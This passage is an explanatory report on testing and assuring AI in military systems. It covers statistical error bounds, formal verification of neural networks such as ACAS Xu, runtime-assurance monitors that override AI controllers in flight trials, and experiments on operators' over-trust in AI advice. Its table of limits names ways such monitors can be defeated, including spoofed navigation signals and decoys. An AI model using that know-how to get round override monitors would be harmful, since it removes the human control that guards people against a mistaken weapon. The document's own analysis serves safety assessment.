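A test range can hide this if testers stock it with equal numbers of targets and harmless vehicles. Because the share of hostile objects is higher, 99% of the same classifier's alarms will be correct. Test reports should therefore give the false-alarm rate separately, and commanders should combine it with the number of hostile objects they expect. For nine in ten alarms to be real among these 10,000 tracks, the classifier could wrongly flag at most about one harmless track in 4,500. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need to run about 13,600 harmless tracks without a false alarm to show that it meets this limit.

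A second sensor could help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first's. If it also had the same error rates, requiring both to agree would leave about one false alarm and 19.6 true ones. But if an airliner's flight path confuses both sensors in the same way, the second adds almost nothing.

Errors also build up along a chain. Suppose a kill chain has 20 steps that software must get right, from matching two radar reports to choosing a launcher, and each step succeeds 99% of the time. If errors are independent, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. To reach 99% overall, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

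The steps may not fail independently. If all 20 fail on the same occasions, the chain still succeeds 99% of the time, and if no two ever fail together, it succeeds 80% of the time. A check halfway along might catch an early mistake and so raise all these figures. But testers usually measure each step on good inputs, and a step may succeed less than 99% of the time when the previous step gives it a bad input. The problem is worse for an AI agent, because its later inputs depend on what it has already done.

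### Proving a property of a neural network

Testing checks a sample of inputs, whereas formal verification tries to cover every input in a chosen region. A user specifies the region (for example, every combination of distance and speed within certain ranges) and a property that the network's output must have throughout it. A solver then searches for an input in the region that breaks the property. If it finds one, the user has a counterexample to run and inspect. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property. The solver may also run out of time before it does either.

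The difficulty comes from the network's nonlinear units. Many networks use ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once the solver fixes which side of zero each unit's input is on, the network reduces to simple linear equations. But a network with 300 of these units has up to 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues, 2017) illustrates its method on a toy network with an input *x* and two ReLUs, whose output is max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*). Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is that the output stays below 1.5. Each ReLU can reach 1, so adding their maximums gives a bound of 2, which is too loose to prove the property. Splitting the region at zero gives a tighter bound. When *x* is positive the second ReLU gives zero, and when *x* is negative the first one does, so the output never exceeds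 1 and the property holds. If the property were that the output stays below 0.9, *x* = 1 would be a counterexample. Practical solvers combine such bounds and splits, and are designed to split as few ReLUs as possible.

The standard test case is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers first stored the right instruction for each situation in a table of more than two gigabytes, then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in under three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs, which are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible instructions: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn. Earlier evaluations had simulated 1.5 million encounters, but the inputs vary continuously, so the networks could still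 give a bad instruction for inputs between the simulated points.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. They proved that 42 networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, under the conditions they set. They also proved that another network always advises a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. The solver ran out of time on a property forbidding strong turns when the aircraft are far apart in height. After 11 hours, it found a counterexample to a different property, an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. The researchers planned to retrain that network.

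People still have to interpret a counterexample. In one case, researchers specified the property that "clear of conflict" should never score as the worst option when the intruder is distant and much slower. Thirty-five networks violated it, but the fault was in the property. The networks' behaviour was acceptable because they have a strong bias towards repeating the previous instruction.

Solvers have improved greatly since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47, at least 35 of which concern the rule about distant intruders. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had mixed results on other networks:

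| Networks | Parameters in each | What may vary | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Positions, headings and speeds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Each pixel, by 1/255 of its range | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | Each pixel, by up to 1–15 steps | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor object recognisers | 0.5–7.4 million | Camera position or angle, very slightly | 93 | 6 | 1 |
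| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network had 138 million parameters, but a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Vision transformers use more complicated operations than ReLUs, and the tool left many problems unsettled on vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller than the largest network. The breadth of the region a proof covers also matters. For the indoor recognisers, that region might allow the camera to shift by a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a drone moves between two video frames. None of the competition networks was a large language model of the kind that would run an AI agent.

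The traffic-sign results also show that test accuracy is a poor measure of resistance to deliberate interference. Two of the three networks read more than 95% of German test signs correctly, yet the tool proved none of the 45 properties and found small pixel changes that broke 36. A proof of stability does not show that a network's answers are correct, because a network can be consistently wrong. The two vision transformers, for example, classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

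Solvers also make mistakes. The organisers marked one answer from the winner and 94 from the fourth-placed tool as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, against the winner's 123. The benchmark's designers had mostly removed cases with known counterexamples, so they warn that the benchmark may not expose false proofs. Many solvers also assume exact arithmetic, but a weapon's computer rounds numbers. A longer-term aim of the competition is for solvers to produce proofs that other programs can check.

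### From one answer to a whole flight

Each ACAS Xu property covers a single run of a network. In flight, the system gives new advice every second, and each turn changes the next set of inputs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether the aircraft would avoid each other. They made the system's task easy by assuming perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every instruction and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

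The search started from situations where the two aircraft were within 500 feet of each other at the same height, then worked backwards one second at a time. It rounded positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks, to keep the number of cases finite. A near-collision was possible if any backward path led to a starting point outside the system's range of about ten nautical miles. The search usually found such a path in less than a minute, and replaying these cases without the rounding also produced near-collisions. In one case, the uncrewed aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

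Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the uncrewed aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found a near-collision in the original system.

They also ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million. When the aircraft stayed at the same height, each batch contained about 17 near-collisions. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, 100 batches produced about seven altogether, so most batches had none. By the 3/*n* rule, a batch with no near-collisions supports a claim of fewer than one failure in 500,000 random encounters. That claim would be true, but it would give no protection against an opponent who could work out the dangerous approach and fly it deliberately.

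### Why nobody can yet specify a lawful target

Every property in these examples is a statement about numbers, unlike "this is a lawful target." To verify that claim, someone would have to define the set of all images that show lawful targets, and no formula does that. Researchers usually prove something easier, that small changes to one labelled image do not change the network's output, and a person still has to supply the label.

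Even a perfect solver could not prove a network right about facts missing from its input. If a truck carrying missiles and a truck carrying pipes for a village well produce identical images from above, a network that receives only the image must give the same answer for both, so it cannot be right about both. Whether an attack is lawful also depends on whether people are surrendering, how many civilians are nearby and what military advantage the commander expects. Some of these facts can change while the weapon is in flight. More sensors would supply some of them, but weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage takes judgment. Browne and Bailey likewise call measuring whether a system keeps to its commanders' goals and rules of engagement "partly a normative judgment".

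One set of competition networks partly avoids the problem of describing images by joining an image generator to a network that estimates the distance to a vehicle. The user can then specify a range of distances and conditions instead of thousands of pixel values. Ladner and colleagues report that the winning tool settled 20 of the 21 problems in this set, proving eight and finding counterexamples for 12. The proofs cover only images the generator can produce, and a real camera may record something else.

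Some parts of a lawful order can be written as numerical conditions that a computer can check, such as "do not attack outside these coordinates", "fire no more than four rounds per authorisation" and "ignore anything slower than 200 metres per second". Engineers can put these conditions in a small, separately checked program that overrides the AI (an example of runtime assurance), without proving anything about the network. Such limits reduce the harm a mistaken weapon can do, but they cannot identify which truck carries the missiles.

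### Simulation and staged use

Demanding complete proof would keep every learned system out of service, including those that make fewer mistakes than tired people. Browne and Bailey accept that complete confidence is impossible and ask instead for documented tests and a clear understanding of a system's limits. They propose a series of gates that the system must pass on the way to full deployment. Simulators and digital twins (detailed computer models of real equipment) make it more practical to run the thousands of simulated sorties an AI system may need.

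Simulation lets testers run many trials at low cost and repeat dangerous or rare events. A programme could run 30,000 encounters in snow without waiting for winter. The resulting bound applies only to the simulated snow, so testers have to repeat some encounters outdoors and compare the results. Bak and Tran's work suggests that simulators are more useful for finding failures than for counting successes. Their directed search found a near-collision between vertically closing aircraft in which the uncrewed aircraft flew at 964 feet per second. In 150 million random encounters of that kind, no near-collision involved an uncrewed aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second.

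Staged use can provide evidence from real conditions. At first, the software can run in the background while people make the decisions, and testers can compare its choices with what the objects turned out to be. Ten sites that each log 100 encounters a day would collect 30,000 in a month. It would be wrong to let the weapon fire to collect this evidence, because a system that errs once in 10,000 encounters would make about three wrongful attacks in those 30,000. If the results are good, the software might next propose targets, and later fire within a small area. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) recommends continued testing and built-in instruments that track performance after fielding, which would show whether the earlier results still hold.

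Running the software in the background can measure error rates around one in 10,000, provided that someone can establish what each object really was. Investigators can often do this in peacetime, but in war the evidence may be behind enemy lines or destroyed. An enemy also has little reason to adapt to software that has never fired a shot, so the first weeks of real use may bring tricks that did not appear in months of background running.

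## Flight trials of software that overrides the AI

In runtime assurance, a simple, separately checked monitor takes over when a complex controller is about to break a safety limit, such as a minimum height. The US Air Force has used the method since 2014 to stop F-16 pilots from flying into the ground, and its test pilots have since flown in aircraft controlled by AI.

### How the override works

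A common version, the Simplex architecture, adds a monitor, a backup controller and a switch to the aircraft's primary controller. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a cycle that the computer repeats throughout the flight:

1. The primary controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, issues a command.
2. The monitor calculates where that command would take the aircraft in the next moment, and whether the backup could still keep it within the limit from there.
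3. If the backup could do so, the switch passes the command on unchanged.
4. If not, the switch sends the backup's command instead, such as "level the wings and pull up".

Engineers usually verify the monitor, the backup and the switch, but not the primary controller. They can therefore retrain a neural-network primary controller without repeating the safety proof, because the proof holds whatever the network commands. But the proof depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft moves. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the method should add to confidence in the primary controller, not replace it.

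The monitor has to look ahead because an aircraft can still be within its limits when it is too late to recover. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which has not hit the wall but cannot stop in time. Engineers can work out all the recoverable situations in advance, but this becomes impractical for complicated aircraft. Alternatively, the onboard computer can simulate the backup manoeuvre in each cycle, though its predictions become less reliable as the manoeuvre gets longer.

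The switch also needs a rule for returning control to the primary controller. If it does this as soon as the danger passes, the primary controller may steer straight back toward the limit, and the aircraft will jerk as control alternates between the primary and the backup. Many designs therefore keep the backup in control until the aircraft meets a separate condition, such as being on a course clear of the ground.

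### When the backup must take over

Suppose an AI-flown aircraft is descending at 100 m/s towards its minimum allowed height, called the floor. The backup can slow the descent at 30 m/s², but takes 0.5 seconds to react.

- Height lost while the backup reacts: 100 × 0.5 = 50 m.
- Height lost while it slows the descent to zero: 100² ÷ (2 × 30) ≈ 167 m.
- Total: about 217 m.

The backup must therefore take over at least 217 m above the floor. If the monitor runs ten times a second, the aircraft drops 10 m between checks. If a check finds the aircraft at 225 m, the monitor has to act then, because by the next check the aircraft will be at 215 m, below the 217 m minimum.

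The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If a heavy weapon load cuts the deceleration to 25 m/s², an aircraft whose backup takes over at 217 m will pass through the floor at about 41 m/s. Engineers add a buffer to allow for such errors, but a large buffer makes the backup interrupt safe flying.

Simplex switches abruptly from one controller to the other. A control barrier function allows a more gradual correction. It is a formula, *h*, for the margin that remains: positive while the aircraft can recover and zero at the last point where it can. In this example, if *v* is the speed of descent and the 50 m serves as a fixed allowance for reaction time,

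*h* = height above the floor − 50 − *v*² ÷ 60

At 100 metres per second, *h* reaches zero at 217 m. The software permits a command only if

d*h*/d*t* + α(*h*) ≥ 0

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin would change under that command, and α is a function that increases with *h* and equals zero when *h* does. In words, the margin may shrink quickly while it is large, must shrink more slowly as it runs out, and may not shrink at all once it reaches zero. Hobbs and colleagues write the same condition as

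*L<sub>f</sub>h*(*x*) + *L<sub>g</sub>h*(*x*)*u* + α(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0

where *x* is the aircraft's state (its height and speed, for instance) and *u* is the command. The first term is the change in margin that would happen without any command, and the second is the change that the command causes. From the permitted commands, the computer chooses the one closest to what the AI requested.

With α(*h*) = 0.5*h*, the condition for this aircraft becomes *u* ≥ 30 × (1 − 0.5*h* ÷ *v*), where *u* is the deceleration. If the aircraft is still descending at 100 metres per second, the software requires:

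| Height above the floor | Margin *h* | Minimum deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 417 m | 200 m | 0 |
| 317 m | 100 m | 15 m/s² |
| 217 m | 0 | 30 m/s² |

Replacing 0.5 with 1 would give the AI more freedom because the software would not intervene until 317 m. The software would then have to brake more sharply. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes uses in car safety systems and in robots that walk across stepping stones.

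### Twelve years of ground-collision avoidance

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

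Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a stored map of the terrain (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). On the F-16 it has only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull. Engineers could check that manoeuvre thoroughly beforehand, and pilots know what to expect from it.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s. Before the system entered service, its backers projected that it would save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the rest of the fleet's life, according to DefenceTalk, and both pilot counts already exceed that projection.

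There is no control group, but an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would be unlikely to survive without the system. Popular Science described two such cases over a Nevada range, in which the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery. When the pilot is conscious, investigators have to judge whether the pilot would have pulled up in time. The system's first save involved a conscious pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the system pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact.

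We can't tell from the saves alone how often the system fails. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying into terrain and says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. Even if there had been 12 saves and no failures, the formula for a clean record would allow a failure rate of up to 22%, so the 98% figure needs other evidence.

Nuisance activations, in which the software takes over without good reason, were a major concern for the designers. They required the software, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. To learn when a takeover would be too early, researchers in a 1995 study had pilots dive at the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots then rated the timing and their own anxiety. The designers concluded that an activation would not be a nuisance if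 it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The aircraft descending at 100 metres per second loses 150 m in 1.5 seconds, so the backup should take over between 217 and 367 m above the floor.

One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably switch Auto GCAS off after a single false activation. Hobbs and colleagues cite studies in which pilots trusted the system more because its manoeuvre matched their training and because they could turn it off. Test pilots also trusted it more when they knew it was 98% reliable. These findings explain why pilots accepted the system, but they do not establish that the pilots' trust was well calibrated. A pilot who switched it off after one false activation, for example, would be trusting it too little, because it could not then recover the aircraft if the pilot passed out.

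Auto GCAS protects against human error, and a dangerous dive is rare for a trained pilot. An AI that often flies close to its limits would need the backup far more often. A backup that fails 2% of the time would fail about once in 50 years if a fleet needed it once a year, but about every five days if AI-flown aircraft needed it ten times a day. Engineers who fit such a system to an AI therefore need to measure how often it activates, as well as how often it works.

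### The X-62A trials

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. Under the Air Combat Evolution programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, it became the first aircraft in which an AI fought a human pilot in a real dogfight. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team went from installing AI agents to flying them against a crewed F-16 in less than a year. The team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The AI flew defensive manoeuvres first, to build up safety before the dogfights.

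Test pilots sat in the X-62A, ready to disengage the AI, but DARPA said in 2024 that they never had to do so during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but 21 flights without an accident would be consistent with an accident rate as high as 13% per flight, even if the software had stayed the same. The team changed an average of almost 5,000 lines per flight. Rapid changes are easier to justify if only the AI changes while the monitor and backup stay fixed, but the line count does not show which of these changed.

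The flights also tested the simulators. Breaking Defense quoted the programme's manager as saying that early flights had revealed no "major problems" but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". A monitor that predicts the aircraft's path can be inaccurate in the same way as a simulator, because both rely on a model of how the aircraft moves.

DARPA measured trust separately, in a small jet trainer whose cockpit sensors recorded pilots' physiological responses. A safety pilot in the front seat carried out the AI's commands by hand, so it seemed to the pilot in the back that the AI was flying. The sensor readings may show when a pilot is uneasy, but researchers would also need to know whether the AI was performing badly at those moments to judge whether the pilot's trust was well calibrated.

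In 2026 the Air Force extended the tests from manoeuvring to sensing. AI agents using an infrared sensor flew the X-62A through 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026). In two other test programmes, the aircraft followed an AI's commands within limits that users had set (Bennet, 2026). Lockheed Martin has also used the aircraft to test missile-evasion software. Pilots remained on board so that they could disengage the AI (The Aviationist, 2026).

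DARPA and the Air Force have since moved the work to ordinary F-16s. A conversion kit lets the pilot flip a switch to change between human and AI control, and leaves the jet's core software unchanged. In DARPA's July 2026 announcement, Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how trustworthy combat AI would be in war. All these aircraft carry a person who can take over, unlike uncrewed aircraft.

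### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The Air Force plans to buy at least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters, by 2032. Anduril's YFQ-44A first flew in October 2025, and the company emphasised that the flight was semi-autonomous (Losey, 2025, *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*). A year later, an F-22 pilot controlled one from the cockpit for the first time (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*). Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A made its first flight that month, which *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026) described as fully autonomous.

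The aircraft have also begun to fire missiles. In July 2026 the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. Air Force Times reported in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) that the missile was inert and the target existed only as digital data. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile "was tracking the target". General Atomics' YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 at a digital target in November, this time from an internal weapons bay, according to Stassis (2026) in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*.

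Both tests built up gradually. Before the YFQ-44A fired, engineers refined and validated the models needed for a safe shot, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. In *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, Rogoway (2026) reported that the YFQ-42A first flew with inert weapons so that testers could check its handling, its data link with the missile and whether it carried out operators' commands precisely.

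These shots are good evidence that the aircraft can carry a missile, receive an order and release the weapon safely. They did not test whether the aircraft can tell an enemy fighter from an airliner, because a digital target is already identified. The Air Force also says that people will make every decision to fire, so the tests did not have AI make that decision. A harder test would put real aircraft in front of the sensors, including friendly and civilian ones, and record which the software proposed to attack.

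### Which limits on weapons software can enforce

Runtime assurance works for a weapon when a computer can measure how close the weapon is to a limit and can take a safe action before the weapon reaches it.

| Limit | What the monitor measures | Backup action | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of a zone | Position | Turn away | False satellite navigation signals |
| Stop after a set time | Time since launch | Disarm or break off | A wrong start time |
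| Use no more than a set number of rounds | Rounds fired | Lock the trigger | A gun that keeps firing while the lock engages |
| Attack only military targets | No direct measurement exists | Hold fire | A decoy or a wrong label |

The calculation for a keep-out zone resembles the one for the aircraft's floor. Suppose a drone that hunts missile trucks flies straight towards a zone at 50 m/s. It reacts in 0.5 seconds and can accelerate sideways at 10 m/s². It gets 25 m closer while reacting and another 50² ÷ 10 = 250 m closer while turning, so the monitor must order the turn at least 275 m from the boundary. If an enemy shifts the drone's estimated position by 300 m, the drone could already be 25 m inside the zone when the monitor acts.

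Ammunition limits need a similar allowance. The Phalanx gun fires 75 rounds a second, so if a lock takes 0.5 seconds to engage, about 37 more rounds will leave the barrel. To keep within a limit of 100 rounds, the monitor would have to trigger the lock after 62. For a single missile, the monitor has to check the limits before launch, because afterwards it can only help if the missile can turn away or destroy itself.

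Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues discuss a design that deals with the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft might fly through a forbidden zone to avoid hitting the ground. That may be acceptable on a test range, but on an armed aircraft's route the zone could be another country's airspace.

Pulling up is usually safe for an aircraft near the ground, but holding fire may not be safe for a ship under missile attack. A monitor that wrongly blocks the ship's gun could get the crew killed, and one that is slow to block it could let the gun hit a friendly aircraft. The designers of Auto GCAS could put "do not interfere" ahead of "prevent collisions" because a conscious pilot would normally avoid the ground anyway. A commander who relies on an AI to choose targets at machine speed has no comparable human backup to catch a wrong choice.

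Target identity is the hardest limit to enforce because the monitor depends on the same sensors as the AI. Auto GCAS also depends on its sensors, and a failed navigation unit could lead it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. It therefore has separate checks for failed equipment and will not act if a system it needs has failed. Such checks can catch a missing signal or an impossible value, but they cannot catch a good decoy, because the camera is working properly and sending a clear picture of something that looks like a missile truck.

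Even a monitor with a separate sensor that the decoy could not fool would need software to interpret the sensor's signals. If that software also learned from examples, the monitor would no longer be the simple program that made verification possible. Simple rules can still prevent some mistakes. A minimum target speed of 200 metres per second would stop an air-defence gun from firing at most helicopters, but not at a friendly jet flying at 250.

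Auto GCAS also has the advantage of a reliable map, because mountains do not move and are not disguised. The nearest equivalent for targeting is a list of hospitals, schools and other protected sites. Software can treat each one as a keep-out zone if the list is up to date. This could stop a drone from attacking a listed hospital, but it would not protect an ambulance driving there.

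## Experiments with operators and command staffs

Software can keep a drone inside a boundary, but it cannot confirm with certainty that the drone has picked the right target. Armed forces usually leave that judgment to a person, who approves or rejects each proposed target. The protection this adds depends on how many of the machine's mistakes the person catches in the time available and how many good proposals the person rejects. Researchers can measure both by giving people advice that the researchers already know to be right or wrong. The US Air Force has instead mostly measured how much faster its staffs can plan attacks with AI.

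### The DASH experiments

The Air Force calls its experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Since April 2025, it has brought programmers, mostly from companies, to Las Vegas to build AI tools alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign weapons during a fight. The battle managers then work through a simulated battle. Each of the first three events covered one step of their work.

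| Event | Task | People alone | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide what can be done about an object | Baseline for comparison | Three times as many valid answers |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about eight seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build a complete plan | About 19 minutes, 48% workable | Under a minute, 97% workable for the best tool |

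*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an account by the Air Force's own public affairs staff, describes the first event, in which US and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. With the software, their average decision time fell to a seventh, and the machine's errors were about as common as people's. Everyone used the software second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

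The reported speed difference is much larger for DASH 2. The times in the table come from Major General Robert Claude, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). They average one plan every 320 seconds for people and one every 0.8 seconds for the software, a 400-fold difference.

Public accounts seem to conflict over how many of those plans would have worked. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reported that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". Days later, Claude told reporters that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for use in cloudy weather. Both accounts can be true, because people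 also make unworkable plans. Henley gives a validity rate for only one tool, 70%, and adds that one change to its algorithm would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, three plans in ten would be unusable, and someone would have to identify them.

Henley reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% were valid, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 bad ones, and an officer who spent a minute on each solution would need 100 hours to check all 6,000.

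Checking also removes most of the software's speed advantage. If an officer took a minute to check each of Claude's ten plans, each plan would take about 61 seconds in total, and the officer and the software together would be about five times as fast as people alone. The Air Force's few figures for people working with the tools are in this range. Decisions were seven times faster in DASH 1, and a captain at a later event reported finishing five or six tasks in the time of one. A unit can get the 400-fold speedup only by skipping most of the checks.

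### Why the best tool scored 97%

In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reported that people from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes to produce plans in DASH 3, and 48% of those plans were workable. The best software tool took under a minute, and 97% of its plans were workable. These figures favor the software, but they compare the best of seven teams' tools with people in general. Henley does not report the other six teams' scores, how many plans the percentages are based on, or whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine.

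Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, added several cautions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately set problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and allowed one hour. Most participants knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand. People forgot parts under pressure, whereas the company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the text for its software to use. The 48% is therefore a poor estimate of what an experienced joint staff would achieve with its own networks and data. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

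The 97% also does not show that developers had fixed the kind of fault Claude described. The simulator could not fully model the weather, so organisers introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. A tool could do very well in that scenario and still choose a heat-seeking weapon on a cloudy day.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools for all three steps, so that one company's output became another's input. If the tools' errors were independent, the chain would be right about 91% of the time with each tool right 97% of the time, but only 34% of the time with each right 70% of the time. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes the captain who completed five or six tasks in the time of one, and reports that the number and quality of plans rose in the second week. By then the programmers had changed the software and the operators had practised with it, so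 the improvement could have come from either change. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysts were still working on the data. In another event that July, the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) describes the event as freeing up operators' attention but gives no figures for speed or validity.

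None of these accounts gives the number of bad plans that operators noticed and rejected, which is the most important number for safety. The Air Force could measure it by slipping known bad plans in among the others.

### Identifying aircraft with an unreliable adviser

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five untimed practice rounds, they completed ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. An adviser then usually made a recommendation, which was sometimes deliberately wrong, and participants could change their answer.

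The survey described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and either extensively tested or "still undergoing testing". The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. An adviser that is right half the time disagrees with a participant in about half the rounds, however skilled the participant is. Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. If they did so only when the adviser disagreed, they switched in about 46% of disagreements.

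People with a middling level of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change an answer on an AI's advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. People were not assigned their level of knowledge or experience, so other differences between these groups may explain part of the pattern.

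Changing an answer can be reasonable. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, when guessing would have produced 50%. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has no good reason to prefer their own answer to the adviser's. The experiment shows that advice sways people who are close to guessing, but a trained recognition crew might behave differently.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers in 14% of rounds with advice, while the civilians did so in 23%. Elsewhere the paper gives lower rates of 6.5% and 11.6%, but the ratio is similar. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough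 to check the answer, the civilians followed the AI's wrong advice in 9% of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias, and suggest that military education and training with AI may be the reason.

The cadets may also have changed their minds less often because they were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians. The researchers adjusted for individual differences in their statistical tests, but a comparison between two existing groups cannot isolate the effect of training. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the test.

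The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the survey called the adviser extensively tested and in 4.6% when it did not. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but the adviser described as extensively tested was wrong about as often as the other one. An officer who relies on an outdated test certificate would make the same understandable mistake.

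The study's conditions were very different from combat. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on an online survey for very little course credit, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Combat adds fear and fatigue, but crews also have experience with their equipment and can ask others for a second opinion.

### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a task closer to a decision to strike. In two experiments, participants distinguished enemy combatants from civilians in ambiguous images and decided whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. The most human-like robot earned modestly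 more trust than the least human-like one, although its advice was no better.

Random advice makes over-trust easy to measure, because any reliance on it is unwarranted. But no army would knowingly field a system that gives random advice, and deferring to a good one is often the right choice. Suppose an operator identifies targets correctly 77% of the time, as the cadets did in practice, and the machine is right 97% of the time. If their errors are independent, the machine will be right in about 91% of their disagreements, so an operator who always deferred would do better than one who never did. But an operator who always deferred would miss the machine's errors in the other 9% of disagreements, which the human check was supposed to catch.

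Both research teams had participants commit to an answer before seeing the machine's advice, but many still changed their answers to follow it. Committing first therefore protected independent judgment less than designers might expect. Recording the first answer is still useful because it lets investigators see later how often the machine changed an operator's mind.

### What officers say about trust

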